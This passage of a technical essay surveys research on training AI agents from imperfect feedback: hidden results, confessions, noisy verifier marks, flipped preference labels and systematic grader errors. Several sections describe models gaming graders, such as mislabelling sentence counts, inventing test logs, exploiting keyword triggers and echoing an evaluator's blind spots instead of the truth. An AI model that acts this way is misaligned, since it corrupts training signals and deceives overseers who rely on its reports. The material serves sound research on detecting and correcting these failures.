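It can also fail when one announcement reaches two agents, as Ertac, Koçkesen and Ozdemir (2016) show with an example in *The Role of Verifiability and Privacy*. Each agent is equally likely to succeed or fail, and the overseer must announce both results or neither. If the overseer gains more from two moderately confident agents than from one confident and one discouraged, it can benefit from announcing the results only when both have succeeded. Silence then covers three equally likely cases, in which both failed, only the first succeeded, or only the second did. An agent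 that hears nothing therefore puts its chance of having succeeded at one in three, which is lower than the initial one in two but above zero.

Ronald Dye described a more common exception in 1985. The agent may not know whether the overseer has a score at all, and an overseer with a bad score can then pass for one with none. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the overseer has no score, and let $t$ be the score at which showing and hiding are equally good. Silence comes either from overseers with no score, for whom the agent's best guess is 50, or from overseers hiding a score below $t$, which averages $t/2$. At the threshold, the agent's estimate after silence must equal $t$:

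$$t = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 50 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{t}{100} \cdot \tfrac{t}{2}}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{t}{100}}$$

The solution is $t = 100(\sqrt2 - 1)$, or about 41. Overseers hide scores below 41 and show the rest. In about 29% of silences, the overseer is hiding a bad score, and the agent cannot tell which ones these are.

If $q$ is the chance that the overseer has no score, the threshold is $100\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$. The overseer can hide scores below 9 when that chance is 1%, and scores below 24 when it is 10%. An overseer who reads only one attempt in ten can hide almost any below-average score, since $q = 0.9$ gives a threshold of 49. Such limited review is more likely when an AI agent produces more work than anyone can review. In an experimental market that King and Wallin ran in 1991, which Ertac and colleagues cite, buyers did not know whether the seller was informed,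 and sellers did not disclose everything, which fits the prediction.

### How people read silence in an experiment

Ertac and colleagues tested the disclosure argument on 132 people, mostly undergraduates, at two Turkish universities. In each group of three, two workers spent two minutes on sums or verbal questions, and the third person, the principal, learned whether each had beaten a randomly chosen target. The workers then stated their chance of succeeding in a second round, under a payment rule that made honest answers the best choice. The principal earned extra only if both workers did the task again, which was more likely when they were more confident, so principals had a motive to hide failure. In the version closest to the theory, principals could privately send each worker either the true result or nothing, and the workers knew that any message had to be true.

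Principals reported 31 of 32 successes but only 22 of 50 failures. Of the 29 silences, 28 therefore concealed a failure, so silence was almost as strong a sign of failure as the theory predicts. But workers lowered their stated chance by an average of only 3.3 percentage points after silence, compared with 7.6 after a reported failure. A reported success raised it by 8.0. With so few silences, Ertac and colleagues could not distinguish the 3.3-point drop from no change.

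They also calculated how far beliefs should have moved under Bayes' rule, and those movements are many times larger than the ones observed. But they warn against comparing the sizes, because the calculation concerns the chance of having succeeded in the first round, while the workers estimated their chances in the second. The fairer comparison, between silence and an open report of failure, also suggests that the workers interpreted silence too favorably.

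The principals seem to have counted on some workers not treating silence as failure. If every worker had done so, hiding a failure would have gained nothing, and a principal with even a slight preference for candour would have reported it. Ertac and colleagues explain the 28 silences with a model in which some workers are naive and leave their beliefs unchanged when they hear nothing, and some principals mind withholding enough to report the failure anyway. The feedback made no significant difference to second-round scores.

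A developer who drops unreported episodes makes the same mistake as a naive worker. In this experiment, dropping them would give a success rate of 58% (31 of 53), when the true rate was 39% (32 of 82). An agent that learns only from reward cannot correct for this, so the developer has to consider the graders' motives beforehand. If graders have seen every attempt and have a motive to make the agent look good, the disclosure argument supports counting their silences as failures. If they have seen only some of the attempts, counting silence as failure would also punish good work that nobody read. Requiring graders to record "not reviewed" separately from "no comment" would remove much of the ambiguity.

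### Findings kept for measurement

Developers also have a good reason to keep some accurate reports out of training. The lookup table fails on the seventh date. If the developer adds that date to the training tests, the agent can pass by storing a seventh answer, and the date no longer shows whether the agent can convert dates. Zhao and colleagues could detect memorised answers in their coding tasks only because the agents had no access to the held-out tests.

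Lie detectors, which look for signs of deception in a model's output or internal activity, raise the same concern. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that developers do not usually train models on the detectors' results, for fear that the models will learn to fool the detectors. Training against a detector can produce either honesty or concealment, depending on the conditions.

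Withheld findings measure the agent fairly only if they come from a random sample of episodes. Suppose the overseer of the 100 episodes picks 30 at random, judges them and sends nothing about them to training. About 18 of the 30 should be successes, which matches the true rate of 60%, and training on the other 70 is slower but not biased. The measurement is imprecise, because a result of 60% from 30 episodes is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 78%.

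Withholding reports of the failures themselves, in order to study them, has a very different effect. Training proceeds the same way whether the overseer withholds a report for study or out of kindness. If the test suite has passed the lookup table, training keeps reinforcing the fault while the overseer documents it. Withholding the report can therefore strengthen a known fault as well as leave it uncorrected.

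OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to have a model report on its own answer without the report affecting the answer's reward. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession, a second output that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and that score applies only to the confession. If admissions lowered the answer's reward, the model could get a higher reward by leaving them out.

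In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labels each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", although the counts are wrong, and then reports in its confession that it did not meet this requirement. The developer now knows that the answer misleads the grader but deliberately keeps that knowledge out of the answer's reward, so the answer keeps any reward it got for the false labels.

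OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model disobeyed and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model disobeyed in half the cases, for example, that share would be 8.8%.

A further experiment used a weak, easily fooled model to judge both answers and confessions. The model being trained learned to write answers that fooled the judge, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure to comply. OpenAI attributes this to an honest account being easier to produce than a coherent invented one. It calls the work a small-scale proof of concept.

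Answers and confessions are rewarded separately, but the same network writes both, so an update that improves confessions can also change answers, just as a reward for correct answers moved Qwen3-8B towards a different style of response. The developer can also link the rewards again. If engineers read the confessions, find that the model labels sentences with false counts, and start penalising those labels, the confessions have affected the reward for later answers. That may well be the right decision, but the confessions are then no longer a purely passive measurement.

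OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour and do not prevent it, so someone still has to decide which findings to act on. It would be hard to defend leaving a fault in place to preserve a measurement when the fault does serious damage, as with the database command that deleted every account. A developer who has found many examples of a fault can train on some and keep a random selection of the rest to check whether the correction worked. With only one example, the developer has to choose between correcting the fault and keeping an independent test of it.

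## Random errors in reported scores

An overseer who sends a report can still get it wrong. Someone who marks thousands of date functions will occasionally pass a lookup table or fail a working converter because they misread a line or a test machine crashed. If such errors are random, a short formula gives their effect on the scores and how much error the training can tolerate.

Let $p$ be the agent's true success rate. The false-positive rate $a$ is the share of wrong answers that the overseer marks right, and the false-negative rate $b$ is the share of right answers that the overseer marks wrong. Right answers then contribute $(1-b)p$ of the passes and wrong answers contribute $a(1-p)$, so

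$$\text{reported rate} = (1-b)p + a(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, an agent that improves from 30% to 50% appears to improve from 31% to 45%, a gain of 14 points instead of 20.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same relation holds for the reward of a single answer. At these error rates, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The policy gradient compares each reward with the average reward, so the constant 0.1 drops out. This leaves a gap of 0.7 between right and wrong answers, compared with 1 under perfect marks. The average update therefore points in the same direction as it would with perfect marks but is 30% smaller.

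If $a + b = 1$, right and wrong answers earn the same on average and the marks carry no information. If $a + b$ exceeds 1, training favours wrong answers. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, a right answer earns 0.5 on average and a wrong one 0.6. The reported rate then rises as the agent gets worse, from 55% when half its answers are right to 60% when none are.

The formula assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Suppose instead that one wrong answer in ten is a lookup table, that lookup tables always pass, and that other wrong answers always fail. The false-positive rate is still 0.1, but training will make lookup tables more common because they get full marks every time. The formula therefore describes the scores at the start of training but isn't useful for predicting later ones.

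### What normalising changes

Many training programs do more than subtract the average. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, a measure of how far they spread. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers then becomes

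$$\frac{1-a-b}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where $q$ is the reported success rate. Random errors now act twice, since they shrink the numerator and also change the spread. The table applies the formula to the error rates above.

| True success rate | Gap with perfect marks | Gap with $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.2$ | Share of the gap that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.3 | 23% |
| 30% | 2.2 | 1.5 | 69% |
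| 95% | 4.6 | 1.7 | 36% |

When scores contain no errors and nearly all attempts fail, the spread of scores is tiny, and dividing by it gives the rare success a very strong push. Errors add false successes to the group, which increases the spread and removes most of that extra push. The same thing happens when failures are rare. The 30% loss is therefore roughly right in the middle of training, but the loss is larger on very hard and very easy questions.

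Normalising also amplifies individual marking errors. Suppose all eight attempts at the date function are wrong. Perfect marking would produce no update. With a false-positive rate of 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one attempt passes by mistake, and a single false pass among the eight gets an advantage of about 2.6. Over many such groups the resulting updates cancel out, because every wrong answer is equally likely to pass by mistake, but each update moves the parameters in an arbitrary direction.

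### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad and colleagues turn the gap into a prediction about the whole course of training. They take one question, treat the agent as choosing between right and wrong answers, and ignore the luck of small groups. With $\eta$ for the learning rate, the success rate changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{1-a-b}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

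One factor $p(1-p)$ comes from how often right and wrong answers appear together to be compared. The other arises because a given change in the parameters changes a probability least when that probability is close to 0 or 1. Every other factor on the right-hand side is positive, so the sign of $1-a-b$ determines whether the success rate rises or falls. If $1-a-b$ is positive, the success rate climbs towards 100%, unless it starts at zero. If it is zero, the success rate does not change, and if it is negative, the agent ends up always wrong.

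Errors below the threshold therefore change how fast the agent learns but not what it eventually learns. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when $1-a-b$ is 0.5. The last stage can slow down much more, because the remaining error after $t$ steps is proportional to $1/t^2$ without false negatives but only to $1/t$ with them. With false negatives, cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many steps, rather than about three times.

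The result also depends on training without a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and many developers include one. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, training with the penalty settles where the push from the rewards balances the penalty. Random errors weaken that push, so training settles closer to the original policy and the final success rate is lower. Random errors also lower the final success rate for any developer who stops training after a fixed budget.

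To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the mark on each answer, independently of the others. They ran every setting five times, with no penalty for moving away from the original policy. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems, where the untrained model scored 12.8%.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $1-a-b$ | Accuracy after training |
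| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction changed at the point the formula predicts. The collapse in the last row is larger than a value of −0.1 would suggest. As a partial explanation, Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers, which the training program cuts off and scores as zero, adding further errors. The runs lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether noisy training would eventually catch up with clean training, which the runs do not test.

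With $1-a-b$ fixed at 0.3, false negatives did less harm than false positives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their result about the last stretch of training, but that result implies the opposite, since it shows false negatives slowing the final approach. Their main equation explains the finding better. At a success rate of 13%, the normalised gap is 1.56 with false negatives alone and 0.68 with false positives alone. When right answers are rare and no wrong answer passes, each pass is reliable evidence of a right answer, even if the overseer misses most of them. When 70% of wrong answers pass, a pass is only weak evidence. The pattern should reverse for an agent that already succeeds most of the time, but these runs never reached that success rate.

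### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much wrong marks harm training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that a model learned almost as well with 20% of its marks flipped. Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that wrong marks did lasting damage, and that earlier evidence that models tolerate them rested on a faulty dataset.

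Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and scored it by the share of tests passed on 90 other problems. The untrained model scored 0.487. In their main experiment the training program flipped every mark for a whole group of 16 answers at once, with a fixed probability, and drew again the next time the same problem came up. Three to six runs at each rate gave these averages over two late checkpoints:

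| Share of groups flipped | Score | Difference from clean marks, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 |

The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from −2.9 to +1.8 points, so a loss of a few points is possible. Plesner and colleagues decline to name a safe error rate.

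The reported peak scores overstate performance in every setting because each run contributes its best checkpoint. In the main experiment, the peaks were 0.888 with 5% of groups flipped, 0.880 with 30% and 0.599 with 50%. A separate exploratory sweep, with a single random seed, gave 0.892, 0.869 and 0.781 at the same rates. The sweep drew false positives and false negatives separately for each group. If only one of the two occurred, every answer in the group got the same mark and the group produced no update about correctness. At 50%, therefore, only a quarter of groups produced an update in the wrong direction, compared with half in the main experiment. In both designs, the marks carry no information about correctness at 50%, but the model could still learn from a penalty for answers without a proper code block, which applied regardless of the marks.

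Flipping a whole group's marks is an unusually mild error. It reverses every advantage and leaves the spread unchanged, so on average the advantages are multiplied by $1 - 2r$, where $r$ is the share of groups flipped. It also has no effect on a group in which every answer is right, because the sixteen marks remain equal. If the program instead flips each answer's mark separately with 10% probability, such a group contains at least one false failure about four times in five. That difference may explain why separate flips did more harm. At 10%, they lowered the peak score from 0.900 to 0.864, which is below the peak with whole-group flips at 30%, although this result comes from only two runs.

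The small loss also reflects the length of training. By the 260th batch, each of the 374 problems had come up about 33 times on average, with a new random draw each time to decide whether the score was flipped. At a flip rate of 30%, roughly 23 of those scores pushed the model in the right direction and 10 in the wrong direction. Rad and colleagues' model was trained on each problem only twice, and at $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$ it achieved only about 70% of the improvement it made with error-free scores.

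Zhu and Kang studied a different kind of error, which comes from wrong reference answers. In mathematics, a verifier usually compares the agent's answer with a stored reference answer, so if the reference is wrong, the verifier makes the same mistake every time that question comes up. Shao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a model trained entirely on wrong reference answers came within 5% of one trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some questions had several valid answers but the dataset listed only one, and in other cases the checking program had not recognised an equivalent form. They then did a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, another model as judge and some manual inspection, which removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 questions.

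On the cleaned set of wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended up 9.0% below clean training on MATH-500 and 10.0% below it on AIME problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The wrong references were the model's own earlier mistakes, so they were easy for it to reproduce, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct references. Judging by the reported score alone would therefore have made training on wrong answers look better than clean training.

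Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions and matching database queries, found errors in 372 and corrected them by hand. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the uncorrected examples than on the corrected ones.

The two sets of percentages measure different things. Flipping half the groups at random leaves marks that carry no information about any question, whereas making half the reference answers wrong still leaves perfect marks on the other half of the questions. This is why Plesner and colleagues found a loss of 53.5 points at "50% noise", while the mathematics model lost far less. At 10% the papers hardly differ. Zhu and Kang report a loss of 1.5%, which lies inside Plesner and colleagues' interval for the same rate (−3.0 to +1.8 points). Their main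 text doesn't state the number of repeated runs, which readers would need to judge so small a difference.

The papers differ in whether repetition cancels the errors. For a single question with a wrong reference, the error-rate formula gives $b = 1$, because every right answer fails, and $a$ equal to the share of wrong answers that match the reference. So $1-a-b$ is $-a$, and training on that question pushes towards the mistake however many correct references the rest of the dataset contains. Further passes strengthen the push. Zhu and Kang make a similar point when they object that random flips are a poor model of rule-based verifiers, which give the same answer the same mark each time. Their result applies to an answer key with errors in it. Plesner and colleagues' result applies to a grader who makes occasional mistakes, and they say that their experiments do not cover persistent blind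 spots.

One of Zhu and Kang's results fits the formula less well. When the reference answers are random whole numbers, almost nothing the model writes can match them, so $a$ is near 0, $b$ is near 1, and $1-a-b$ is near 0. Training should therefore have left the model almost unchanged, but its accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model's. Normalising may be the cause, because a single accidental match in a group of 16 answers gets an advantage of almost 4.

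### Correcting the marks

If a developer knows the error rates, the formula can run backwards. Cai and colleagues replace each reward $\tilde R$ with

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - a}{1-a-b}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its reward averages 1, and a wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its reward averages 0, as with perfect marks. However, individual rewards vary more than they would with perfect marks, and the variation becomes severe as $a + b$ approaches 1.

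This backward correction has no effect if the program normalises the rewards afterwards. The correction only scales and shifts the rewards, and normalising undoes both by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards in the update without normalising them.

Their second method, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, $b$. It multiplies the gradient for a passing answer by $b$ and for a failing one by $b - 1$, here 0.2 and −0.8. These weights average $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$ for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. On average, the update therefore only makes wrong answers less likely, and it points in the same direction as the clean gradient. When Cai and colleagues injected errors at these rates into mathematics training, both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with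 error-free scores. The forward correction was also less sensitive to a mistaken estimate of the rates.

A developer can estimate the false-negative rate $b$ by rechecking a sample of rejected answers. Rule-based checkers often reject right answers in an unexpected form, such as 12/36 where the key has 1/3. Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV, a small model that judges whether each rejection was a mistake. Suppose the checker passes 60 answers and rejects 100, and TinyV overturns 4 of a sample of 20. That implies about 20 false negatives among 80 right answers, so $b$ is about 25%. This differs from the share of rejections that are mistaken, which is about 20% here. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis that measured the share of mistaken rejections and found that over 38% of the answers a rule-based system had rejected were right.

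Appeals can also change the marks, by restoring the reward of any answer whose appeal succeeds. Cai and colleagues compared these uses on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Model as judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
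| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Three of the four models did slightly worse with appeals alone than with the plain checker. This is probably because TinyV sometimes upholds an undeserved appeal, which turns a correct rejection into a false positive. The appeals were more useful for estimating $b$, and the forward correction gave the best average for every model. The corrected runs also skip the usual normalising, which may explain some of their advantage.

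Cai and colleagues then tested error rates that were not constant. They set the false-positive rate to 20% and the false-negative rate to 5% or 45% depending on the answer's format, and the same answer to the same question always got the same mark. Although $1-a-b$ was at least 0.35 for every format, uncorrected training reduced accuracy to 17.6%, below the untrained model's 20.3%. A positive value evidently doesn't guarantee that uncorrected training will improve accuracy when errors are not random. Training with the two corrections reached 31.2% and 31.9%.

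Zhu and Kang had no such success with wrong reference answers. They gave the forward correction the true error rate, but with half the references wrong, neither it nor four other modified algorithms consistently beat uncorrected training. On the database queries, the correction left models 5.1% to 16.3% behind those trained on the repaired examples. A single value of $b$ cannot describe a dataset in which $b$ is 0 for some questions and 1 for others. Only repairing the key recovered the missing right answers in these experiments, because reweighting the marks cannot supply an answer that the key does not contain.

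### Flipped preference labels

Errors in preferences call for a correction that works on each comparison separately. An annotator who compares two date functions may click on the wrong one, or have no real preference and be forced to choose. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known method that fits a policy to comparisons without a reward model, treats every such label as correct. For two answers A and B it computes a margin

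$$d = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training and $\beta$ is a scale. The chance that a person prefers A is then $1/(1+e^{-d})$, and training adjusts the policy to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

A flipped label does disproportionate harm in DPO, because DPO changes the policy most when the label contradicts it. If the policy rightly favours A with a margin of 3, it gives A a 95% chance of being preferred. A correct label then has a weight of 0.05 in the update, while a flipped one has a weight of 0.95, about twenty times as much. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) report in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO's results get steadily worse as the share of flipped labels grows.

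If every label flips with the same probability $r$, the chance that a recorded label favours A is $r + (1-2r)$ times the true chance, which is the error-rate formula with $a = b = r$. Several earlier corrections assume such a common rate, so they cannot tell which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues give each comparison its own reliability $w$, between 0 and 1, and minimise the sum over all comparisons of

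$$-\log\left[\tfrac12 + \left(w - \tfrac12\right)m\right] + P(w)$$

The agreement $m$ is $\tanh(d/2)$ if the label favours A and $-\tanh(d/2)$ if it favours B. It ranges from −1, where the policy completely disagrees with the label, to 1. At $w = 1$ the first term is the ordinary DPO loss. At $w = \tfrac12$ the comparison has no influence, and at $w = 0$ it counts as if the annotator had picked the other answer.

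Without the second term, the method could discount any label that conflicts with the policy. The penalty $P(w)$ discourages this by increasing as the weight $w$ falls below 1. With $u = -\log w$, it equals $\lambda u - u^2/(2\gamma)$ up to $u = \gamma\lambda$ and stays at $\gamma\lambda^2/2$ beyond that, where the developer chooses $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. The penalty rises steeply at first, so a label that fits the policy or conflicts with it only mildly keeps a weight of exactly 1. Because the penalty then levels off, the weight of a strongly conflicting label can fall to 0.

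The procedure starts with an ordinary DPO fit. It then rescales the margins by a measure of their spread, updates each weight with a closed formula, retrains with the new weights and repeats. With $\lambda = 1.72$, for example, a label keeps its full weight as long as $m$ is above −0.46, and a label with $m = -0.8$ drops to a weight of 0.71 on the first pass. Lowering a weight reduces the penalty for lowering it further, so repeated passes can reduce the same label's weight to zero.

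Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped. They report that their method's win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons its answers win, did not fall as the share of flips grew. It also exceeded the win rate of ordinary DPO on clean labels and matched the strongest recent alternative. Merely undoing the added flips should not beat training on clean labels, so either the original labels also contained errors or the method's weighting helps in some other way.

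Having only one label per comparison limits what any such method can detect. If flipped and correct labels are equally likely, the best possible test misjudges a label with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, even when the true margin $d$ is known. This is about 5% at a margin of 3 and close to 50% when the two answers are about equally good. Luo and colleagues prove that their method finds the flips above a certain margin even if a fixed share of all labels is wrong, but the proof covers a simplified linear model and requires the initial fit to point in the right direction.

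That requirement matters when an overseer knows something most others don't. Suppose most annotators see only test results and prefer the lookup table to a converter with a small bug, while one reads the code and prefers the converter. The initial fit will match the majority's preference, so the careful annotator's label will look like a flip. The method may then reverse the one truthful report of the fault. It lists the labels it has reversed, so a developer can have someone reread those pairs before the next round of training.

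## Systematic errors that the agent can learn

Suppose 70% of a coding agent's answers are right and 10% of the overseer's marks flip at random. The agent's average reward is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If the agent gets 80% right, the average rises to 0.74, so better work still increases the reward. Now suppose the overseer marks accurately, except that any answer with a convincing test log passes, even if the agent invented the log. An agent that always invents a convincing log gets an average reward of 1.0, whether or not its code works.

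*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, not on anything else about the question or the response. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. An agent can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but not a random one.

As with the lookup tables that always pass, an error rate measured before training may not reveal this problem. If the agent attaches an invented log to one answer in a hundred, the false-positive rate is only 1%, but training reinforces invented logs as much as good code. If inventing logs is easier to learn than writing good code, the agent soon attaches one to every answer and its success rate stops improving.

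### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built errors like these into a verifier for decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, and used a second, accurate verifier to track how many answers were actually correct.

| Error in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
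| --- | --- |
| Moderate random errors | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Slower still, but accuracy rises |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

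False negatives mostly slow training, because the agent can learn to avoid them and still has to answer correctly to earn a reward. When the verifier rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo padded its answers with repetitive English words, which the language detector failed to recognize as English. False positives did lasting harm. With the verifier that accepted near misses, the false-positive rate reached almost 100% by about the 50th training step, so its marks no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones.

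The two keywords had different effects because each brought other behaviour with it. The model that learned to write "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning. The model that learned to write "python" produced something like a program, followed by a made-up output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the true advantage $A^*$, calculated from accurate marks, over the set $S_t$ of answers that contain the trigger $t$:

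$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Suppose half of all answers are right, so a right answer has a true advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. Then $C$ is +0.3 for "Certainly" if 80% of the answers containing it are right, and −0.4 for "python" if 10% of the answers containing it are right. In tests with many three-token triggers, common triggers led to collapse when $C$ was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative $C$ usually disappeared before they did any damage.

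A verifier that makes fewer errors early in training can still do more harm. If the true answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, an agent whose arithmetic is slightly off does best by aiming at 100. A verifier that accepts only 100 to 110 makes fewer mistakes at first, but the same agent then does best by aiming at about 105. Egashira and colleagues found that one-sided ranges like this gave worse results than the wider symmetric range, especially for OLMo.

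In runs where accuracy had levelled off, using the accurate verifier in one step out of ten mostly restored normal learning, though more slowly. Preventing collapse required using it in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Once every answer contains the trigger, the faulty verifier gives them all the same mark, so only the accurate verifier still trains the model.

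The researchers chose these triggers by hand, and real errors may be harder to find. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a test suite already in use, in which weak tests pass wrong programs that look like honest attempts and contain no suspicious keyword to search for.

### Why a capable agent predicts its evaluator

In these experiments the models came across the errors by trial and error. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves what an ideally capable agent would do. The paper studies how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot check. It calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable.

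In one of their examples, an agent judges whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer marks its judgements. The agent earns 1 if its answer matches the engineer's best guess and 0 otherwise. Let $Y$ be the truth, $E$ the engineer's guess and $o$ what the agent observes. The engineer makes a learnable mistake if, in some training situation,

$$\arg\max_y P(E=y \mid o) \neq \arg\max_y P(Y=y \mid o)$$

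With a systematic error, the engineer's most likely verdict can differ from the most likely truth. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that a function is faulty, but the function comes with an invented log, and the engineer accepts 90% of functions with such logs. If the agent is rewarded for matching the engineer's verdict, it gets 0.9 on average for answering "correct" and 0.1 for answering "faulty". If the engineer instead ignored the log and made random slips 10% of the time, "faulty" would get 0.86 on average, and the agent would get more reward for answering honestly.

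Random errors can also count as learnable under this definition if they mostly go one way. Suppose the engineer never rejects good code but accepts 40% of faulty code at random. An agent that gives a function a 30% chance of being correct can expect the verdict "correct" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. The agent cannot cause the engineer's errors, but it earns more reward by taking them into account. Friedl and colleagues say only that noisy mistakes "may" leave the agent with an incentive to be honest.

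The other main concept is robust capability. An agent is defined as a rule that selects a policy for each situation, and it is robustly capable over a set of situations if the policy it selects in each one has the highest possible expected reward. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, such an agent gives the evaluator's likely verdict, since that answer earns the most reward. To show that the answer is also dishonest, the proof must establish that the agent knows the answer is wrong. It relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, under which an agent that adapts almost perfectly to every change in its environment must have an accurate model of it.

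That last step is questionable because it requires good performance under changes that training may never have included, and because the theorem cited in the proof assumes that the agent's observations are enough to determine the truth. A less capable agent might share the engineer's mistake, and its wrong answer would then be honest.

The impossibility theorem itself covers an evaluator whose marks are perfect throughout training. It has four premises:

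- The agent's reward depends on matching the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training.
- The evaluator would make a mistake in at least one situation outside training.
- The training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, so it may produce any agent that does as well as possible in the training situations.

When the truth and the evaluator's verdict always coincide in training, an agent that aims at the truth and one that aims at the verdict both earn full marks, so a training method that is indifferent between them may produce either. Outside training, the agent that aims at the verdict says that code is correct when it has a subtle bug the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no such method can guarantee an honest agent. Their theorem doesn't give the probability of getting a dishonest one.

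Indifference is the easiest premise to deny. Real training starts from a particular model and changes it in small steps, so it is more likely to produce some high-scoring agents than others. Honest agents may be more likely, perhaps because reporting one belief is simpler than modelling an engineer's blind spots, though the opposite is also possible. Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so a developer who wants a guarantee would need evidence about which agents training tends to produce. Their paper limits the result to feedback based on behaviour and suggests research on feedback from methods that examine the model's internals. The premise about mistakes outside training is harder to deny, except for questions that the evaluator can always settle.

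### When the overseer sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies training on preferences from an overseer who reads an agent's log but doesn't see everything the agent did. Let $G$ be the true value of what the agent did and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value that the overseer estimates from the log. The overestimate is $\max(0, G_{\text{obs}}-G)$ and the underestimate is $\max(0, G-G_{\text{obs}})$. Ordinary training on the overseer's preferences maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$.

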